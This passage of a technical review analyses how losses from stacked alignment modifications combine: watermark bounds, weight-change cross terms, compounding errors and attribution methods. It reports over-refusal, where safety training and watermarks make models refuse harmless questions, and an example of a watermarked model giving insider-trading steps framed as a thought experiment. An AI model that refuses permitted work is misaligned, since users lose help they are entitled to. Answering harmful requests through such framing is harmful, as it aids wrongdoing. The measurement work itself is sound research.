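With e = 0.001, the limit is 9.5% for 100 tokens and 63% for 1,000.

The worst context determines e, even if that context almost never occurs. *Rethinking the Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a bound that avoids this problem by adding up the average distance at each position, taken over the contexts that one of the two models produces. *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) proves a similar result by switching from one system to the other a token at a time and applying the triangle inequality.

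A developer should add these distances up rather than average them. Suppose safety training raises the probability that a response to a harmless question opens with a refusal from 1% to 4%, and changes nothing after the first word. Over 500 tokens, the average distance is only 0.00006 per token, but 3% of the answers have become refusals. *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes the related point that early changes affect more of the text that follows.

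### Why the limit is often too high

The growth from one token to many depends on what kind of change a component makes. Kontorovich compares two cases with the same distance of 1/n at each of n independent positions. For n = 1,000, they could look like this:

- A component inserts a stray symbol that the baseline never uses, with a probability of 0.1% at each position. After 1,000 positions, 63% of responses contain at least one. The limit is exact.
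- Two systems choose between two synonyms 1,000 times. One picks the first synonym 50.05% of the time and the other picks it 49.95% of the time. The distance for the whole response is at most 1/√1,000, or about 3%.

A few extra uses of one synonym are hard to tell from chance, but a single stray symbol gives the component away. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give a formula that covers both cases. For n independent choices with probabilities p and q, the distance is, up to a constant factor, the smallest of

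1, n|p − q| and √n |p − q| / √((p + q)(2 − p − q))

Changes to rare events tend to grow in proportion to length, while small shifts between common choices tend to grow with the square root of length. These rates are only a guide for text, because real tokens depend on one another. Avital and colleagues conclude that the total cannot be calculated from the separate distances alone, even approximately.

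The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence can give a better limit. It is the average of ln(P(x)/Q(x)) over responses drawn from P, and it adds up exactly over the tokens of a response. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, use it to show that if the divergence is at most δ per token, the total variation distance over T tokens is at most √(Tδ/2). For δ = 0.0001, the distance for a single token is at most about 0.7%. Over 100 tokens, the side-by-side argument limits the distance to 51%, while the KL limit is 7%. Over 4,096 tokens, the limits are nearly 100% and 45%. However, the KL divergence is infinite if a component bans even one word that the baseline might use, so it doesn't help with many filters.

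Such bounds can become useless for long texts. Li and colleagues calculate that a standard bound on one error in reinforcement learning reaches 1,677 for responses of 4,096 tokens, although the reward lies between 0 and 1. Their best replacement bound is 4.1 in the same example, which still exceeds the maximum reward.

Even the exact total variation distance between two models can be much larger than the loss of quality, because it covers every possible test, including tests that have nothing to do with quality. For example, someone with the right key can recognise a watermark in almost every sufficiently long and unpredictable response, so for that key the distance between the marked and unmarked models is close to 1. Yet Google's raters found no significant loss of quality from the SynthID-Text watermark.

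### Adding up undetectable components

Undetectability avoids this problem by counting only efficient tests that lack the key. The triangle inequality works for such tests too. Let D be any efficient program that tries to tell two systems apart, and let pᵢ be the probability that it outputs 1 when it questions the system with the first i components. Then

|p₀ − pₖ| ≤ |p₀ − p₁| + |p₁ − p₂| + … + |pₖ₋₁ − pₖ|

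If every component is undetectable, every term on the right is negligible. Cryptographers call this a hybrid argument because the systems in between are part baseline and part full stack. If each term is at most 2⁻⁴⁰, about one in a trillion, 1,000 components together have less than a one-in-a-billion chance of changing D's verdict. Christ and colleagues use this kind of step when they replace their pseudorandom function with a truly random one.

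The argument has several conditions:

- **Each component must be undetectable on a model that already has the earlier ones.** Christ and colleagues' watermark meets this condition.
- **The components must use independent keys.** Suppose one component picks between synonyms using secret coin flips, and another picks between two styles of punctuation using the same flips. Each set of choices looks random, but the two sets match, and a simple program could notice.
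- **The other components must run efficiently.** The proof turns a test of the whole stack into an attack on one component, and the attacker has to run the rest of the stack itself.
- **The number of components must not grow faster than a polynomial in the key's length.** Otherwise many negligible terms could add up to a noticeable one.

Under these conditions, the attribution guarantee for one undetectable watermark extends to several undetectable components, even if the stack also contains ordinary ones.

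The amount of randomness in a model's sampling limits how many undetectable watermarks are worth adding. Once the key and the label are fixed, Christ and colleagues' watermark determines every later bit of the response. A second watermark of the same design, added on top of the first, would have no choices left to influence, so it would cause no loss but also leave no mark.

### Several changes to the same weights

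Safety training and other fine-tuning change the model's weights, and their costs can combine in a different way. Training a network means lowering its training loss, a number that measures how badly it does on the training examples. (The training loss is a property of one model, unlike the other losses here, which are falls in a quality measure.) Write θ for the baseline's weights, δᵢ for the change that component i makes to them, and Δ for the sum of all the changes. For small changes, the training loss ℓ rises by approximately

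ℓ(θ + Δ) − ℓ(θ) ≈ gᵀΔ + ½ ΔᵀHΔ

Here g is the gradient, which gives the slope of the training loss in every direction, and H is the Hessian, a matrix that describes how the slope changes. At the bottom of a valley the slope is zero, and only the second term remains. Multiplying it out gives

Σᵢ ½ δᵢᵀHδᵢ + Σᵢ<ⱼ δᵢᵀHδⱼ

The first sum contains the performance loss from each change alone. The second contains a cross term for every pair of changes, and these terms determine whether the combined loss is equal to, smaller than or larger than the first sum.

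Suppose that moving any one of ten weights by one unit raises the training loss by 0.1, and that the increase grows with the square of the distance. If ten components each move a different weight by one unit, the loss rises by 1. If all ten move the same weight by one unit in the same direction, that weight moves ten units and the loss rises by 100 × 0.1, or 10.

The total cost depends on how well the changes align. Let ρ be the cross term of a pair divided by √(δᵢᵀHδᵢ × δⱼᵀHδⱼ). It works like a cosine, except that directions in which the training loss curves more steeply count for more. Two changes with ρ = 0 are orthogonal in this curvature metric. If ten changes cost 0.1 each and every pair has the same ρ, the total cost is 1 + 9ρ.

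| ρ for every pair | Total rise in training loss |
|---|---|
| −1/9 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 5.5 |
| 1 | 10 |

Similarity between components therefore limits the total loss when they spoil tasks, but increases it when they shift weights. Ten components that spoil the same tasks cause no more loss than one, because a task can be spoiled only once. If all ten push a weight the same way, however, the loss is a hundred times that from one, because the weight can keep moving away from its best value. Even an alignment of 0.1 between the pushes nearly doubles the total loss compared with no alignment.

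Engineers who change networks in other ways face the same cross terms. *SOSP* (2021), a method for removing parts of a network to make it smaller, keeps these terms to account for the joint effect of several removals. *Low-Rank Hierarchical Merging for Efficient Long-to-Short Reasoning* (2026), a paper on merging the weights of different models, replaces the full Hessian with its average curvature. ρ then becomes the cosine of the ordinary angle between two weight changes, which is easy to compute. But this approximation works only if the changes don't line up with the directions of highest curvature, and the changes from training on two safety datasets that both teach a model to refuse might line up with them.

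### When the expansion fails

The calculation assumes that the baseline model is at a minimum of the loss being measured, where the slope is zero. *VisionMX* (2026), a study of compressing image models, warns that pretraining alone doesn't guarantee this. Even a model at the minimum of its training loss is unlikely to be at the best point for mathematics or politeness. If the slope isn't zero, the slope term can dominate for small changes, and its effects add. Ten identical changes that each lower performance by 0.1 through the slope alone would lower it by 1 in total, not 10. Changes in a helpful direction would improve performance.

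The changes must also be small. *A Stability Analysis of Fine-Tuning a Pre-Trained Model* (2023) tested the approximation by randomly disturbing fine-tuned models, and found it acceptable for disturbances up to about 3% of the weights but worse for larger ones. Fine-tuning itself had moved the weights by only about 1%, which suggests the approximation is acceptable for a single component. But ten 1% changes in the same direction would move the weights by 10%, so the approximation is least reliable when it predicts the largest total.

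A quality measure can also change suddenly while the training loss changes smoothly. A small shift in the weights may leave every benchmark answer unchanged, or it may make the model refuse many borderline questions at once.

Finally, the calculation treats each weight change as fixed, as if the developer had trained the components separately and then added up the changes. Developers usually train in stages, so a later stage starts from weights that earlier stages have already changed, and it may undo some of the damage they caused. For example, OpenAI recovered much of the lost performance in InstructGPT by mixing text from the model's original training into the later training. Watermarks, filters and standing instructions don't change the weights, so the calculation doesn't apply to them.

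### Five hundred steps in a row

A small loss at each step matters much more when a task has many steps, such as a long programming job. If each step succeeds independently with probability p and any error ruins the task, a task of n steps succeeds with probability pⁿ. For a task of 500 steps, lowering the success rate per step from 99.9% to 99.8% lowers the chance of completing the task from 61% to 37%.

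Ten components could cause that fall if each raised the error rate per step by 0.01 points and these increases added up. An ordinary benchmark of short questions would almost certainly miss each increase.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) rearranges the formula to find how many steps a task can have before the success rate drops below a chosen value s, which is ln(s)/ln(p). For a 50% chance of success, that is about 693 steps at 99.9% accuracy per step and 346 at 99.8%, so doubling the error rate halves the length of task a model can manage. *LEAD* (2026) describes a similar pattern in practice, with accuracy falling rapidly over long sequences of steps even when every step is easy.

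However, *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* also finds that real models don't have a constant success rate per step and may correct their own mistakes. Uneven error rates across tasks can reduce the compounded loss. If half of all tasks had no errors and the other half had an error rate of 0.2% per step, the average would still be 0.1%, but 68% of the tasks would succeed instead of 61%.

Correction makes a bigger difference. If the model notices and repairs a share c of its errors before they do any harm, only 1 − c of them count:

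| Share of errors repaired | Success over 500 steps at 99.9% | Success at 99.8% | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 37% | 24 points |
| Half | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| 90% | 95% | 90% | 5 points |

These figures leave out the extra time that repairs take. They also treat the repair rate as fixed, although a component might lower it too. For instance, safety training that teaches a model to reason less could make it less likely to check its work. If a component doubled the error rate from 0.1% to 0.2% and also cut the share of errors repaired from 90% to 80%, the success rate would fall from 95% to 82%.

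The design of the surrounding system can determine whether an error is repairable. If a filter blocks a harmless step and ends the session, the whole task fails. If the system instead passes the blocked step to another model, as Anthropic does with Claude Fable 5, the task can continue.

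## What has happened when modifications were combined?

No published study appears to have measured the total performance loss from all the alignment modifications in a commercial system. Only the companies can remove the safety training or filters from their models for comparison, and they have mostly published results for finished products. Researchers have combined two or three components on small open models, or given a model hundreds of instructions at once. In some of these experiments, the combined loss was almost exactly the sum of the separate losses. In others, one component undid the effect of another while scores on general benchmarks barely changed.

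### A watermark on top of safety training

Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025), in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*, added watermarks to seven models that had already been through alignment training. They ran their main tests on four small models and repeated them on three larger ones, with up to 27 billion weights. They tried the red-green watermark and Aaronson's, which they call the Gumbel watermark. There were three tests:

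- **Truthfulness.** The models answered questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark built around common misconceptions, and GPT-4o mini scored each answer from 0 to 5.
- **Safety.** The models received 3,819 harmful requests, and an automatic judge counted the unsafe answers in categories such as malware and economic harm.
- **Over-refusal.** The models received 680 harmless questions, 180 of them from XSTest and 500 from a similar set called OR-Bench.

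All four small models became less truthful under both watermarks, and the drop was larger under the red-green one. Of the larger models, Mistral-Small-24B became much less truthful, while Qwen2.5-14B and Gemma-27B hardly changed.

Safety and over-refusal moved in opposite directions on different models:

| Model | Watermark | Refusals of harmless questions | Unsafe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | Red-green | +14.2% | Fewer |
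| Phi-3-Mini | Gumbel | +43.5% | Fewer |
| Qwen2-7B | Red-green | −7.0% | +1.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | Gumbel | −9.1% | +3.9% |

With the watermark, Phi-3-Mini became more reluctant to answer anything that sounded dangerous, whether or not it was harmful. A developer who tested it only on harmful requests would mistake this for an improvement in safety. Qwen2-7B became more willing to answer both harmless and harmful requests. LLaMA-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B also gave more unsafe answers, with almost no change in how often they refused harmless requests. In one example, a prompt asked LLaMA how to commit insider trading without getting caught. It declined without the watermark, but with the red-green watermark it offered a "thought experiment" with numbered steps.

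The percentages could be shares of all the questions or changes relative to each model's starting count. Phi-3-Mini refused about 100 of the 680 harmless questions without a watermark, so a rise of 43.5% could mean 296 more refusals or 44. The larger number seems more likely because Verma and colleagues give a figure of 0.4% for the stable over-refusal of LLaMA and Mistral. If that is a relative change, one extra refusal would exceed 0.4% unless the model had already refused more than 200 questions, and these two models refused few.

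Watermarking also affected larger models. Qwen2.5-14B became more cautious under the red-green watermark, while Mistral-Small-24B and Gemma-27B gave more unsafe answers under both the red-green and Gumbel watermarks. Among Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, the larger ones were less sensitive to the red-green watermark but more sensitive to the Gumbel one. These tests all used a temperature of 1. On LLaMA, the damage became noticeable only above about 0.6, and products often run at around 0.7, so a deployed model might show a smaller shift.

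The red-green watermark may affect refusals because its key divides the vocabulary without regard to meaning. Verma and colleagues suggest that words a refusal needs, such as "dangerous" or "authorities", may land on the red list while "ingredients" lands on the green one. The effect can be large. If a model opens with a refusal 20% of the time and with help 80%, then at δ = 2, a key that makes only the refusing word green raises the refusal rate to 65%, and a key that makes only the helpful word green lowers it to 3%.

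These results are marginal losses, because every model already had safety training. The researchers would also have had to watermark a helpful-only version of each model to calculate the interaction. But a watermark can hardly damage refusals that a model never learned, so at least the safety losses probably come from combining the watermark with safety training.

### Why did the Gumbel watermark change anything?

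The Gumbel result is harder to explain. Aaronson's rule gives every token its original probability when averaged over keys, so a model should refuse a given question as often with the watermark as without it. Verma and colleagues accept this but argue that the watermark restricts the randomness of sampling, which changes the sequence of tokens in each text and therefore the model's behaviour.

That explanation can hold for a single key, but it can't be right for the average over keys. As long as the random numbers are fresh, the proof covers the whole path of a response, and whether the response is a refusal depends only on that path.

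Sampling noise is too small to explain the biggest shifts. If Phi-3-Mini's answers are independent draws and it refuses about 100 of 680 questions, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of at most 13 refusals. Even under the smaller reading of the Gumbel result, the increase of 44 refusals is more than three times that. But chance could explain the 1.2% rise in Qwen2-7B's unsafe answers under the red-green watermark.

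But the answers aren't independent if they share a key. Chat software usually puts the same few marker tokens between the user's question and the model's answer. If the watermark hashes only those tokens, it uses the same random numbers to choose the first word of every answer, as in the film-review example, and that word often determines whether the model refuses.

Suppose the model has only two ways to open, a refusal with probability q or help with probability 1 − q. In terms of the alarms in the proof of Aaronson's rule, the refusal goes off first if

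E_refuse/q < E_help/(1 − q), which is the same as q > E_refuse/(E_refuse + E_help)

The fraction on the right, u, depends on the key but not on the question, and it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. So under a single key, the model refuses every question whose q is above u and answers the rest.

For example, suppose the 680 harmless questions consist of 180 that the model refuses half the time and 500 that it refuses 2% of the time. Without a watermark, it would refuse about 100 of the 680.

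| Value of u | Share of keys | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | 2% | 680 |
| 0.02 to 0.5 | 48% | 180 |
| Above 0.5 | 50% | 0 |

The average over keys is still 100, as the theorem requires, but every key gives a result far from 100. Asking more questions of the same kinds wouldn't help, because they would all share the same u.

Key reuse could produce the larger reading of the Phi-3-Mini result, 396 refusals instead of 100, but only with an unlucky key. If 396 questions each had a refusal probability above u, the unmarked model would refuse more than 396u questions on average. Since 396u can't exceed 100, u must be below about 0.25, which is true of at most a quarter of keys.

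This would also explain why different models shifted in different directions. Models with different vocabularies get different random numbers for their opening words, even from the same key. Models in the same family usually share a vocabulary, and the Qwen2.5 models shifted the same way as Qwen2-7B under the Gumbel watermark, towards fewer refusals and more unsafe answers.

Checking this requires knowing how many keys Verma and colleagues tried and how many preceding tokens the watermark hashed, and they don't seem to report either number for these tests. If the hashed tokens included part of the question, each question would get its own random numbers and the biases would mostly cancel out. An appendix mentions "different seeds across prompts". If that means different keys, it would be evidence against key reuse, but it may only mean that different preceding words give different hash results.

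One unlucky key is a less convincing explanation for the truthfulness results, because a random key should raise truthfulness about as often as it lowers it, and the scores fell on all four small models. A cause that always lowers the scores seems more likely. Repeated runs of tokens could lower them by trapping the model in loops.

A change to the sampling rule could have the same effect. Verma and colleagues modified the Gumbel watermark because the standard version always gives the same answer to the same prompt, and their repair needs several different answers. Their software multiplies each probability by a random factor derived from the key, rescales the results and makes a fresh random draw. The modified watermark is no longer distortion-free. A token with a probability of 90% falls to 81.6% on average, and by the same calculation "hill" after "The ball rolls down the" would fall from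 99% to about 96%. The model would pick some other word nearly four times as often, much as it would at a higher temperature.

The paper presents the harmful shifts as effects of the standard, distortion-free version. If the tests used the modified rule instead, the results would not conflict with the theorem. The code is public, so someone could check which rule was used and repeat the tests over 50 or 100 keys. If the average returned to the unmarked model's score, the cause would be key reuse. Otherwise, it would be the sampling rule or its implementation.

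Until someone does this, the experiment is no reason to doubt the theorem, but it is a good reason to worry about distortion-free watermarks with a fixed key. SynthID-Text at K = 1 could have the same problem if the marker before each answer fills all four tokens that SynthID-Text hashes, but an undetectable watermark could not.

### Choosing among several answers

Verma and colleagues propose a repair called Alignment Resampling, which generates two to four answers to each prompt from the watermarked model and returns the one a reward model scores highest. With four answers per prompt, all four small models were at least as truthful as their unwatermarked versions. Unsafe answers fell in most categories, often below the unwatermarked level, and over-refusal also fell. A different reward model gave similar results, except that Phi-3-Mini refused slightly more harmless questions under the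 red-green watermark.

Their theory of the repair assumes that reward scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If the watermark lowers the average score by ε, then the best of n watermarked answers compares with a single unmarked answer as follows:

change in average score ≥ σ√(ln n / (π ln 2)) − ε

The gain is about 0.56σ with two answers and at least 0.80σ with four, so the second answer helps more than the third or fourth. Choosing the most fluent answer instead (the one with the lowest perplexity), which can still be unsafe, didn't help under the red-green watermark and helped only slightly under the Gumbel one.

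The comparison favors the watermarked model, though, because it gets several attempts and the unmarked model gets one. Suppose unmarked answers average 70 on some reward scale and watermarked answers average 67, both with a standard deviation of 10. The best of two watermarked answers averages 72.6, which beats 70. But an unmarked model with two attempts would average 75.6, so resampling gives users better answers without reducing the 3-point loss from the watermark.

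It also doubles the computation for generating text, because the model writes two answers. The added delay can be much smaller, because the software can generate the answers in parallel and the reward model scores each one in a single step. It has little effect on detection. On LLaMA, the share of watermarked texts that the detector missed went from 6.5% to 6.4% for the red-green watermark and from 2.5% to 3.3% for the Gumbel watermark.

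### Editing, unlearning and compression

Kolbeinsson, O'Brien and colleagues (2024), in *Composable Interventions for Language Models*, tested 417 combinations of three kinds of change to a model's weights, mostly on Llama-3 8B:

- **Knowledge editing** corrects individual facts. The researchers made 50 edits at a time, using a specialised editor called MEMIT or one of two kinds of fine-tuning, and measured the share of questions that then got the new answer.
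- **Unlearning** removes dangerous knowledge. They measured it with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on biosecurity and cybersecurity. A model that has forgotten everything scores 25%, the result of guessing, so a lower score is better.
- **Compression** makes a model cheaper to run. Pruning sets some of the weights to zero, and quantization stores each weight with fewer bits.

Of these, unlearning most clearly counts as an alignment modification. Compression matters too, because nearly every deployed model is compressed, and this could damage the results of the developer's earlier modifications.

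The results allow a rare check on whether losses add up. Llama-3 8B scored 62% on MMLU, a test of broad knowledge, before any change. MEMIT and Wanda, a pruning method that removed a quarter of the model's weights, each lowered the score by 1 point on its own, to 61%. RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles the model's internal representation of dangerous topics, lowered it by 5 points on its own, to 57%.

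| Combination | Sum of separate losses | Measured loss, depending on order |
|---|---|---|
| MEMIT and Wanda | 2 points | 2.8 or 3.1 points |
| RMU and Wanda | 6 points | 4.9 or 6.4 points |
| MEMIT and RMU | 6 points | 5.8 or 6.1 points |
| All three | 7 points | 5.6 to 8.1 points |

Averaged over the six possible orders, the loss from all three components is 7.2 points, almost exactly the 7 points obtained by adding their separate losses. The paper rounds the separate scores to whole percentages, so the combined loss could be anywhere from about 2 points below the true sum to 3 points above it. Still, these three components show no sign of the runaway growth in loss that would follow if they all changed the same weights in the same direction.

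Gradient difference, another unlearning method, behaves quite differently. It trains the model away from the right answers on dangerous topics while also training it on ordinary text. Alone, it lowers MMLU by 10 points. AWQ, a quantization method, lowers it by 2 points at four bits per weight. Applying both lowers it by about 20 points in the better order and 27 in the worse one. When gradient difference is combined with Wanda, a pruning method, the loss is only about 4 or 5 points, although the separate losses add up to 11.

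Combining Wanda with gradient difference made the unlearning less effective. The model still scored at least 35% on WMDP, whichever was applied first, against 26% with gradient difference alone. A smaller total loss in performance can therefore look like a gain from combining modifications when one has stopped another from working.

### Does the order matter?

To measure the effect of order, Kolbeinsson and colleagues apply two interventions i and j both ways round and compare the scores. For a test whose score κ runs from 0 to 1, with higher scores better, they define

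- Order Sensitivity = | κ(i, then j) − κ(j, then i) |
- Order-free Error = 1 − the better of the two scores

When the researchers made MEMIT's edits and then pruned the model with Wanda, 70% of the edits survived. When they pruned first, 95% of the edits worked. That gives an Order Sensitivity of 0.24 and an Order-free Error of 0.05. (The printed formula for Order-free Error takes the worse score, but the paper's text and numbers use the better one.) The MMLU scores were 58.9% and 59.2%, so someone who looked only at this general benchmark would have thought the order made no difference.

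It is doubtful that this example generalises far. Heavier pruning, at 35% of the weights, left 85% of the edits working, compared with 70% after the lighter pruning. The same pair had an Order Sensitivity of 0.00 on Mistral 7B and 0.01 on Yi 1.5 9B. The instruction-tuned version of Llama-3 8B showed a gap of only 5 points.

Other pairs depended on order even more. When gradient difference was combined with edits made by fine-tuning, 99% of the edits worked in the better order and about 32% in the worse one. With RMU in place of gradient difference, the order changed the result by only 1 point.

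RMU and MEMIT combine well when RMU changes the third layer and MEMIT changes the fourth to the eighth. The results hardly changed when the researchers made them change the same layers, so two modifications can evidently share layers without interfering much. The curvature calculation would allow this if their weight changes were close to orthogonal.

The researchers tried MEMIT, RMU and Wanda in all six orders on two versions of Llama-3 8B. "Edits" is the share of edits that worked.

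| Order | Base: MMLU | WMDP | Edits | Instruction-tuned: MMLU | WMDP | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, RMU, MEMIT | 56.4% | 30.8% | 99.2% | 57.6% | 31.5% | 86.7% |
| Wanda, MEMIT, RMU | 55.2% | 31.3% | 95.9% | 59.1% | 34.7% | 99.1% |
| MEMIT, Wanda, RMU | 54.6% | 27.6% | 99.5% | 54.3% | 27.0% | 94.6% |
| MEMIT, RMU, Wanda | 54.2% | 28.0% | 99.5% | 54.6% | 27.4% | 91.5% |
| RMU, MEMIT, Wanda | 54.3% | 28.2% | 94.7% | 54.5% | 26.3% | 74.8% |
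| RMU, Wanda, MEMIT | 53.9% | 28.2% | 93.0% | 53.8% | 26.4% | 86.0% |

Kolbeinsson and colleagues advise developers to compress first, unlearn next and edit last. The table supports this advice only weakly. On the base model, the two orders that begin with editing kept the most edits. On the instruction-tuned model, edit retention was 12 points lower with the recommended order than with the order that puts unlearning last.

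The orders that prune first give the highest MMLU scores on both models. But they also give the highest WMDP scores, which means the model has kept more of its dangerous knowledge too. A developer who chose the order with the highest MMLU score would therefore give up some safety.

Some of the differences between orders must also be noise. With MEMIT alone, 89% of edits worked, but 99.5% worked when MEMIT was followed by both pruning and unlearning. Damaging a model's weights twice is unlikely to improve earlier edits. The paper reports small standard errors for its pairs, but results seem to vary more between experiments than those errors suggest.

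The editing experiments also give some evidence on the effect of many small changes. Each batch of 50 edits lowered MMLU by about 1 point with any of the three editing methods, an average of about 0.02 points per edit. But with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 5.5 to 19.3. The model had become much worse at predicting ordinary prose, though it could still answer multiple-choice questions almost as well as before.

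These edits were all made at once. A company that corrected its model every week would start each round from weights that earlier rounds had changed, and a single batch of 50 edits doesn't show what a thousand such rounds would do. Because the 50 facts were unrelated, the result may also understate the risk for alignment training, where successive rounds often teach related behaviour.

### Hundreds of instructions at once

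Standing instructions are the easiest modification to add in large numbers. In *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?*, Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues (2025) asked 20 models to write a business report while following between 10 and 500 instructions, each of which was to include a particular keyword. With 500 instructions, the best model followed 68% of them.

The models didn't all decline in the same way. Kutomanov (2026), in *Instruction Capacity*, summarises the three patterns that Jaroslawicz and colleagues found:

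- o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are reasoning models, followed almost everything up to a certain number of instructions and then declined quickly.
- GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined steadily.
- GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout declined fastest at the start.

The pattern of o3 and Gemini can mislead a developer who adds instructions one at a time. Each addition seems harmless until the prompt reaches the limit, and the developer then blames whichever instruction came last. At around 150 to 200 instructions, the models also neglected instructions late in the list more often than those near the beginning, so order matters for prompts as well as for weight changes.

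The 68% figure is already out of date. In 2026 Arize, a company that sells tools for monitoring AI systems, reran the test on newer models. Its blog post *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* reports roughly a tenfold improvement in a year. The post was not peer-reviewed, but a large improvement is plausible.

Much of the decline can be explained without interference between instructions. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports GPT-4o's success rate on each of 15 formatting instructions given alone. GPT-4o always followed the instructions to include a title and to avoid commas, but it met an exact character count only 62% of the time. If the instructions had no effect on each other, the success rates would multiply, and GPT-4o would follow all ten instructions in a typical set about 34% of the time. Kutomanov quotes a measured success rate from the same work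 of 21% for ten instructions. If that figure is also for GPT-4o, the instructions probably interfered with one another, though the choice of instructions could account for some of the gap.

The same multiplication makes a model unlikely to follow every rule on a long list. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) gave models between 10 and 160 rules in different formats and positions. According to Kutomanov, with 80 rules, almost every answer from all five models broke at least one, regardless of format or position. A model that follows each of 80 rules 95% of the time would follow them all less than 2% of the time, even if the rules didn't interact.

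The number of instructions seems to matter more than which ones they are. *When Instructions Multiply* reports that a simple statistical model based only on the number of instructions can predict performance with an error of about 10%, even for combinations not used to fit it. A developer could therefore test some of the possible prompts and estimate performance on the rest, at least for instructions as simple as these.

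Kutomanov tried to remove the remaining differences between instructions. He gave GPT-4o mini rules that each replaced one word with another in meaningless text, and used a program to check 642,430 replacements. The model could follow 37 or 38 rules before its accuracy fell below 95%. When every word in the text needed replacing, it could follow only 18 or 19. So accuracy depends on how often the rules apply as well as how many there are. A safety instruction about weapons, which rarely applies, may take up less of a model's capacity than a rule about the style of every sentence.

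All of these tests count how many instructions a model follows, but a developer may also need to know how much a long list of standing instructions lowers quality on the user's own task. Kutomanov's review describes a 2026 experiment in which Mittal combined formatting requirements with other tasks and measured this kind of drop. A requirement about the form of the answer reduced one model's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 93% to 27%.

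That loss is more than twice as large as the 31-point loss that DirectRefusal caused in a reasoning model, and it came from a formatting requirement, without any training. This result is from one model, and other requirements may reduce performance very little. Because a formatting rule looks harmless, a developer might well add one without rerunning the arithmetic test.

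## How can a measured loss be traced to one component?

Suppose a developer reruns the tests and finds that the full stack scores 2.6 points below the baseline. The stack consists of safety training (A), a standing instruction (B) and an output filter (C). The developer measures the loss for every combination of the three, and we assume for now that the measurements contain no error.

| Components | Loss in points |
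|---|---|
| A | 1.0 |
| B | 0.4 |
| C | 0.5 |
| A and B | 1.8 |
| A and C | 1.4 |
| B and C | 0.9 |
| A, B and C | 2.6 |

Safety training lowers the score by 1.0 point when added to the baseline and by 1.7 points when added to a model that already has the other two components, so the developer has to choose the comparison that fits the decision.

### Adding one component or removing one

The simplest method is to add each component to the baseline on its own, which takes n + 1 versions for n components. Here the losses are 1.0, 0.4 and 0.5, which sum to 1.9 and leave 0.7 points of the total unexplained.

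Ablation, the opposite method, removes one component at a time from the full stack and also takes n + 1 versions. The loss without safety training is 0.9 points, so removing it recovers 1.7 of the full stack's 2.6-point loss. Removing the instruction recovers 1.2 points, and removing the filter recovers 0.8. Together these figures sum to 3.7 points, which is 1.1 more than the full stack loses.

Interactions explain both errors. Safety training and the instruction lose 0.4 more together than separately, while safety training and the filter lose 0.1 less, so the pairwise interactions add a net 0.3. A further 0.4 appears only when all three components are present. Adding each component alone misses these interactions. Removing each one alone from the full set counts each pairwise interaction twice, once for each member, and the three-way interaction three times, for a total of 1.9 + 2 × 0.3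 + 3 × 0.4 = 3.7.

The two methods also give different rankings of the components. When each component is added alone, the filter looks slightly more harmful than the instruction. But dropping the instruction improves the finished product more than dropping the filter does. It recovers 1.2 points, three times the loss the instruction causes when added alone.

Removal can also miss a loss completely. If safety training and the filter block exactly the same harmless questions, removing either one changes nothing, although together they cause the whole loss. *Verify Claims, Not Scores* (2026), which tests the parts of an automated investment system, allows for this. If replacing a part with an ideal version brings no improvement, it records the part as "unresolved", because a later part may be hiding the benefit. *Helpful or Harmful Data?* (2024) describes a similar problem with training data,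 where the measured importance of an example drops sharply once the training set contains a similar one.

A developer can add each component alone to the original model, remove each one from the full model, and compare the results. If adding a component lowers the score by 1.0 point but removing it raises the score by 1.7, it must interact with at least one other component. If the two figures agree, positive and negative interactions may still be cancelling out. Running both methods for n components requires testing 2n + 2 versions of the model. That covers all eight combinations of three components, but only 22 of the 1,024 combinations of ten.

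### Why removing training is expensive

A developer can switch off a filter, an instruction or a watermark in minutes. Removing safety training requires weights that never went through it. If safety training was the last stage, the developer can use a copy saved just before it. Otherwise, the developer has to repeat every later stage.

With four training stages, removing each in turn takes six extra stage runs: three to leave out the first stage, two for the second, one for the third and none for the last. Producing every combination takes 15 stage runs, compared with four for the product. If the stack also has six components outside the weights, the developer can test each of the 16 resulting models in 64 settings without further training.

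Switching off part of a finished model takes less compute than retraining the model without it. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (2026) did this with small models, and warns that the resulting loss shows how much the finished model depends on a part, not how well a model retrained without it could do.

*ShapleyLaw* (2026) divided credit among the languages in a model's training data by estimating how much each one contributed at every step of a single training run. An exact answer for K languages would have required pretraining 2ᴷ − 1 models. A developer could probably use the same method for safety examples mixed in with other training data. However, the estimate would describe only the run that took place, and couldn't show how later steps would have gone without those examples.

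### Testing combinations

In a full factorial design, the developer tests every combination of components. A component's average effect is the loss from adding it, averaged over every combination of the other components. For safety training, the average effect is (1.0 + 1.4 + 0.9 + 1.7) / 4, or 1.25 points. It is 0.70 points for the instruction and 0.55 for the filter.

*More Is Not Always Better* (Liu, 2026) tested all 32 combinations of five additions to an AI agent, a model that works through a task in several steps. The additions were planning, tools, memory, structured reasoning and reflection on the agent's own work. Llama 3.1 8B attempted the same 100 questions with each combination. It scored 0.284 with tools alone and 0.210 with all five, on a scale from 0 to 1.

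When Liu repeated some of the combinations ten times with different random seeds, these scores fell to 0.233 and 0.177. Tools alone were still significantly better, but other results changed more. Tools with planning, reasoning and reflection ranked third among the combinations with tools in the single run, but had the lowest average of the eleven combinations that Liu lists for the repeated runs. Even measuring every combination can therefore give a misleading ranking if each is measured only once.

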